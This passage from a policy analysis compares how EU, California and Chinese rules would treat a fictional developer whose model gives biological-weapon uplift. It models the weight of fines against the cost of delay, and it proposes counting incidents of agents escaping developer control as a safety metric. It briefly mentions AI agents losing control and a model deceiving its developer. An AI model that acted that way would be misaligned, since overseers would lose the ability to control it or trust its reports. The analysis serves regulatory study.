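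Leslie himself warned that companies may pursue a grade and neglect what it was meant to measure. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) reported his example of American health insurers, which might change their behaviour to earn the best grade even if the criteria did not suit them.

Requiring every developer to run the same tests would make it harder for them to choose convenient ones. But developers could train their models for those particular tests, and the tests would soon be out of date. Developers would find it harder to satisfy outside evaluators with little effort if the evaluators chose some of the tests without telling them in advance. The AI Office has the power to arrange such evaluations, but California does not, and the Illinois audit does not cover the quality of the tests.

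### Whether anyone can measure rare disasters

Even foodborne illness was too irregular to give a clear result. In an earlier version of their paper, Ho and colleagues explained that a few outbreaks cause the vast majority of hospital admissions for foodborne illness. Researchers can therefore mistake the end of one outbreak for the success of a policy, and a study designed carefully enough to avoid that mistake may miss a substantial effect.

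Catastrophes are far rarer than outbreaks. Suppose that without any law, frontier AI would cause a catastrophe once every 50 years on average, and that a good law halves the rate. The chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe would be about 82% without the law and 90% with it. Legislators would learn almost nothing from a quiet decade about whether the law worked, and they could measure its effect only after enough catastrophes had happened to compare.

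Researchers who study mines avoid this problem by counting smaller events. The United States had only five mining disasters between 2000 and 2014, by the count Christensen and colleagues cite, but it had enough injuries and violations to compare thousands of mines. For AI, the equivalent might be the number of times a developer loses control of an agent. If a developer had 80 such incidents a year and a new rule halved them, chance could hardly explain the fall, because a count of 80 normally varies by about 9 from year to year.

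A raw count of incidents would be misleading if it didn't account for how many agents a developer ran. Mining injury rates are calculated per 200,000 hours worked, and an AI regulator could similarly ask for incidents per million hours of agent activity. The regulator would also have to check how thoroughly each company monitored its agents, because companies with weaker monitoring would miss more incidents and could appear safer than they were.

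Small accidents are also an imperfect guide to large ones. On 20 April 2010, managers were visiting the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that led to lost working time. The rig exploded that evening, and 11 people died. Its record on injuries such as falls and crushed fingers had been a poor guide to the condition of the well. Similarly, the number of AI agents opening forbidden files might fall steadily while the danger from biological misuse grew, so a regulator would need separate measures for each kind of risk.

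## One dangerous test result under each set of rules

Suppose a developer finds, before releasing a new model, that the model gives people substantial help towards making a biological weapon and that its safeguards sometimes fail. A signatory of the EU's Code of Practice would probably have to hold the model back. Under California's SB 53, whether the developer could release the model would depend on what it had promised in its own framework. Under China's Framework 2.0, the developer would be free to release it.

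### The company and its test

The company and its figures are fictional. The example assumes that:

- the company had worldwide revenue of $50 billion last year;
- it is based in California, sells its models in the EU and has signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter;
- it trained the model with 3 × 10^26 operations, which is above both compute thresholds;
- 40 volunteers with biology degrees each tried to plan how to make a dangerous pathogen, and experts judged 11 of the 20 plans made with the model workable, but only 2 of the 20 made with a search engine;
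- those volunteers used a version of the model without safeguards, and when the company switched the safeguards on, 3 of 50 expert testers still got the same help;
- repairing the safeguards and testing them again would take a month, and each month of delay would cost the company $600 million in profit, because customers would go to competitors.

### Under Article 55 and the Code of Practice

The company has to take the result seriously, because biological weapons are one of the four risks that every signatory must assess. The *Code of Practice* (2025) describes this risk as including "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors. A rise from 2 workable plans to 11 fits that description well.

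The company then applies its own acceptance criteria. In this example, its framework allows the release of a model this capable only if no expert tester gets past the safeguards. Three testers did, so the company cannot judge the risk acceptable. It has to reduce the risk and assess it again before going further with the model. It might be able to release the model sooner to a few vetted laboratories, since the Code lists staged access among its examples of safeguards, but it would have to show that the remaining risk was acceptable.

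Now assume the framework tolerates a failure rate of up to 10%. Three failures in 50 is 6%, so the company could conclude that it may release the model to everyone. The Code sets no maximum failure rate, but it requires safeguards to be robust under adversarial pressure. If each attempt has a 6% chance of success, an attacker who tries 50 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, unless the company blocks them after the first failed attempts. The AI Office could reject the 10% criterion for that reason.

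Under the Code, the company could also loosen its criteria after seeing the result. It would have to record its reasons in the version it sends to the AI Office, and a change made the week after a bad test would be hard to explain.

The company doesn't have to report the result to anyone right away, since a test that harmed nobody is not a serious incident. The AI Office would normally learn of it from the Model Report, which is due by the day of release. The report must compare the risk when safeguards are on with the risk when testers have fully drawn out the model's abilities, so the company could not properly leave out either half of its finding.

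The result might not surprise the AI Office, because a signatory's framework has to estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far. Outside evaluators would probably know about the result too, because the company could hardly claim the exemption from outside evaluation for models similar to one already shown to be safe.

The Commission might not act against the company before it releases the model. In October 2026 a Commission official said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless a model got out of the test environment and affected the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Under that approach, the company could keep the dangerous model in its laboratory without facing action under the Act, even if continuing to work on it broke the Code.

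### If the company releases the model in the EU anyway

The AI Office could question the company and evaluate the model, and the Commission could then restrict or withdraw it. But according to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers commitments to mitigate the risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action.

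The company could therefore release the model in June, earn money from it over the summer and promise in September to install the safeguards it should have had at the start. Article 93 does not specify whether such a declaration rules out a fine for the months without those safeguards. The company would argue that it does. If the Commission often accepted that argument, developers would learn that they could release models first and negotiate safeguards afterwards.

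If the Commission pursued a fine, the company would struggle to argue that the law was too vague for it to have been negligent, because it had the test result and had written down the criterion that the model failed. At 3% of worldwide turnover, the fine could reach $1.5 billion.

In October 2026 Virkkunen said that if a company calls its own system very dangerous, in her opinion it shouldn't put the system on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. This is a sensible rule for companies to follow, but enforcing it would be risky, because a company that expected trouble for calling its model dangerous would have a reason to describe it more mildly.

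### Under SB 53, with a precise promise

California's officials would probably not learn of the result before release either. It is not a critical safety incident, because nobody has been hurt and the model has not deceived its developer. Large developers also send summaries to the state, but these cover the risks from using their models internally, and this test measured what outsiders could do with the model.

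The result concerns catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it if the help was "expert-level". The company might argue that the model only repeated what anyone could find elsewhere, which the definition excludes. That argument would be difficult to make because the volunteers with a search engine did much worse in the company's own test.

Suppose the company's framework contains this sentence: "We will not release a model that gives substantial help towards a biological weapon until 50 expert testers have failed to get past its safeguards." Three testers have succeeded, so the framework bars the company from releasing the model. If the company releases it anyway, it breaches its duty under SB 53 to comply with its own framework, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

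If the developer also falsely stated that it had followed its framework, that would be a second violation, and leaving the result out of its transparency report would probably be a third. The maximum penalty would then be $3 million if a court counted each failure once.

The company could also lawfully delete the sentence, publish the new framework with a justification and then release the model. Withdrawing even a precise promise before breaking it would therefore expose the company to embarrassment but no penalty under SB 53.

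### Under SB 53, with a vague promise

If the framework instead promises only to "assess biological risks and apply mitigations appropriate to the model's capabilities", the company can release the model on schedule. It has assessed the risk, and its safeguards stopped 47 of 50 testers, so the Attorney General would struggle to prove that the safeguards were not "appropriate".

The company must still tell the truth. Its transparency report has to summarise the assessment and its results, though the company may redact details that would help someone repeat the three successful attacks. Readers would learn that the model can help people towards a biological weapon and that its safeguards sometimes fail, but the company would still sell it.

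The state could not use SB 53 to stop the release or fine the company for it. The company's openness would also weaken a deception claim like the one against OpenAI.

### Under Framework 2.0

If a Chinese company of the same size got the same result, the framework's most relevant advice would be to keep sensitive data about biological weapons out of training. That advice comes too late for a finished model, unless the company retrains it without the data or tries to remove the knowledge. The recommended emergency stop would not help much, because a model that answers a dangerous question is working normally.

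The framework does not oblige the company to report the result or delay the release. The company could ignore the advice without penalty under the framework, though it might worry about its relations with the Cyberspace Administration. Sheehan and Singer judged in October 2025 that China gave development more weight than risk "in both rhetoric and practice", which suggests that officials would not have been quick to intervene.

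### When a penalty outweighs a month's delay

A company that cares only about money will delay the release if the penalty for not delaying (*F*), multiplied by the chance of having to pay it (*p*), is larger than the cost of the delay (*D*), or *p* × *F* > *D*. Here *D* is $600 million.

At the EU's maximum fine, *F* is $1.5 billion. The fine deters the company only if *p* is above 600/1,500, or 40%. A company that put *p* at 20% would expect to lose $300 million by releasing early and $600 million by waiting, so it would release early.

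| Penalty | Assumed size | Chance needed to outweigh $600 million |
|---|---|---|
| EU fine at the ceiling | $1.5 billion | Above 40% |
| EU fine at half the ceiling | $750 million | Above 80% |
| EU fine at a third of the ceiling | $500 million | Too small even if certain |
| SB 53, three violations | $3 million | Too small even if certain |
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | Too small even if certain |
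| Framework 2.0 | None | No penalty to weigh |

Nobody knows the real value of *p*, because as of early December 2026 the Commission was not known to have fined anyone under Article 55. The size of the fine is uncertain too. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and take account of commitments made under the Code. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

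The cost of delay matters just as much. If the repair took two months, *D* would be $1.2 billion and the fine would deter only if the chance of being fined were above 80%. If it took more than two and a half months, waiting would cost more than the maximum fine, so even the certainty of that fine would not deter. The fine therefore deters least when the safeguards need the most work, which may be when the model is most dangerous.

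The company would also pay a fine later than it earns the profit from an early launch. If the Commission takes three years and the company expects to earn 10% a year on its money, the $1.5 billion is worth about $1.13 billion today, and *p* has to exceed 53%. Revenue growth would lower that threshold, because the ceiling depends on turnover in the "preceding financial year", which probably means the year before the decision. If the company's revenue had doubled by then, the ceiling would be $3 billion and a 27% chance would be enough.

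One SB 53 penalty of $1 million equals about ten minutes of this company's revenue. If delay costs $20 million a day, the company would wait at most 72 minutes to avoid a penalty it was certain to receive. Even the $10 million maximum in the earlier version of the bill would have justified only half a day's delay.

### What the sum leaves out

**Market restriction.** If the EU accounts for a quarter of the profit from the launch, or $150 million a month, a six-month ban there would cost the company $900 million. If the company saw a 35% chance of such a ban and a 20% chance of the maximum fine, it would expect to lose $315 million from the ban and $300 million from the fine. Neither expected loss would deter it alone, but together they slightly exceed the cost of waiting.

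This assumes that the company launches everywhere at once. It could instead release the model in the United States immediately and in the EU a month later, which would cost only $150 million. Article 55 generally applies to models on the EU market, so the company would probably also avoid the fine. A heavier EU fine would then not delay the American release, and a pathogen made in the United States with the model's help could still reach Europe.

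**Repeated violations.** If a court counted each day of the month in which the company sold the model without the promised safeguards as a separate SB 53 violation, the maximum penalty would be $30 million, still only 5% of the cost of delay. In the EU, a longer breach can lead to a larger fine, and a company that had already been fined could expect closer attention at its next release.

**Lawsuits.** Victims could sue after an attack, but a company cannot pay more than it is worth. If releasing the model early adds a one-in-1,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the total expected harm is $1 billion. If the company is worth $500 billion, its own expected loss is at most $500 million, so the delay is worth its cost to society but not to the company. The lawsuits might also fail, because proving which model helped an attacker might be difficult.

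SB 53 could deter the company through bad publicity. If an honest transparency report would cost it customers worth more than $600 million, it would rather wait a month and publish a better result. But the fear of losing customers also gives it a reason to hide the result, and SB 53's penalty for that is again at most $1 million. It could also skip the test and have nothing to report. The EU's rules are much better here, because a signatory can't skip the test, and the fine for giving the Commission a misleading answer to a formal request can be as large as the fine for the original breach.

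**Staff who may report.** SB 53 protects the people who ran the test if they report the danger to the Attorney General, even if the company has broken no promise. A court can order the company to stop retaliating before the case is decided. The Act's list of protected recipients doesn't include foreign regulators, so a tester in San Francisco who wrote to the EU's AI Office might have to rely on other law for protection.

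A report to the AI Office could still affect the company's decision more than a report to California. If the company thought that a likely leak raised the chance of the maximum EU fine from 20% to 50%, the expected fine would rise from $300 million to $750 million, and waiting would become the cheaper choice. In California, the same leak could make the penalty certain, but the penalty would still be too small to affect the decision.

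### Who can reject the developer's judgement

In every case the developer designs its own tests and thresholds. The table assumes that the EU company has signed the Code and that its American release follows the same timetable.

| | Article 55 and the Code | SB 53, precise promise | SB 53, vague promise | Framework 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who designs the tests and thresholds? | The developer, usually with outside testing as well | The developer | The developer | The developer, in practice |
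| Who must learn of the result? | The AI Office, normally by the day of release | The public, by the day of release | The public, by the day of release | Nobody |
| May the developer release at once? | Only if it can justify the risk as acceptable | Only if it first withdraws the promise | Yes | Yes |
| Who can reject its thresholds? | The AI Office | Nobody; the Attorney General can only enforce them | Nobody | Nobody under the framework |
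| What can happen if it releases anyway? | Required mitigation, restriction or recall, and a fine of up to $1.5 billion | Up to $1 million per violation | Nothing under SB 53 if its report is truthful | Nothing under the framework |
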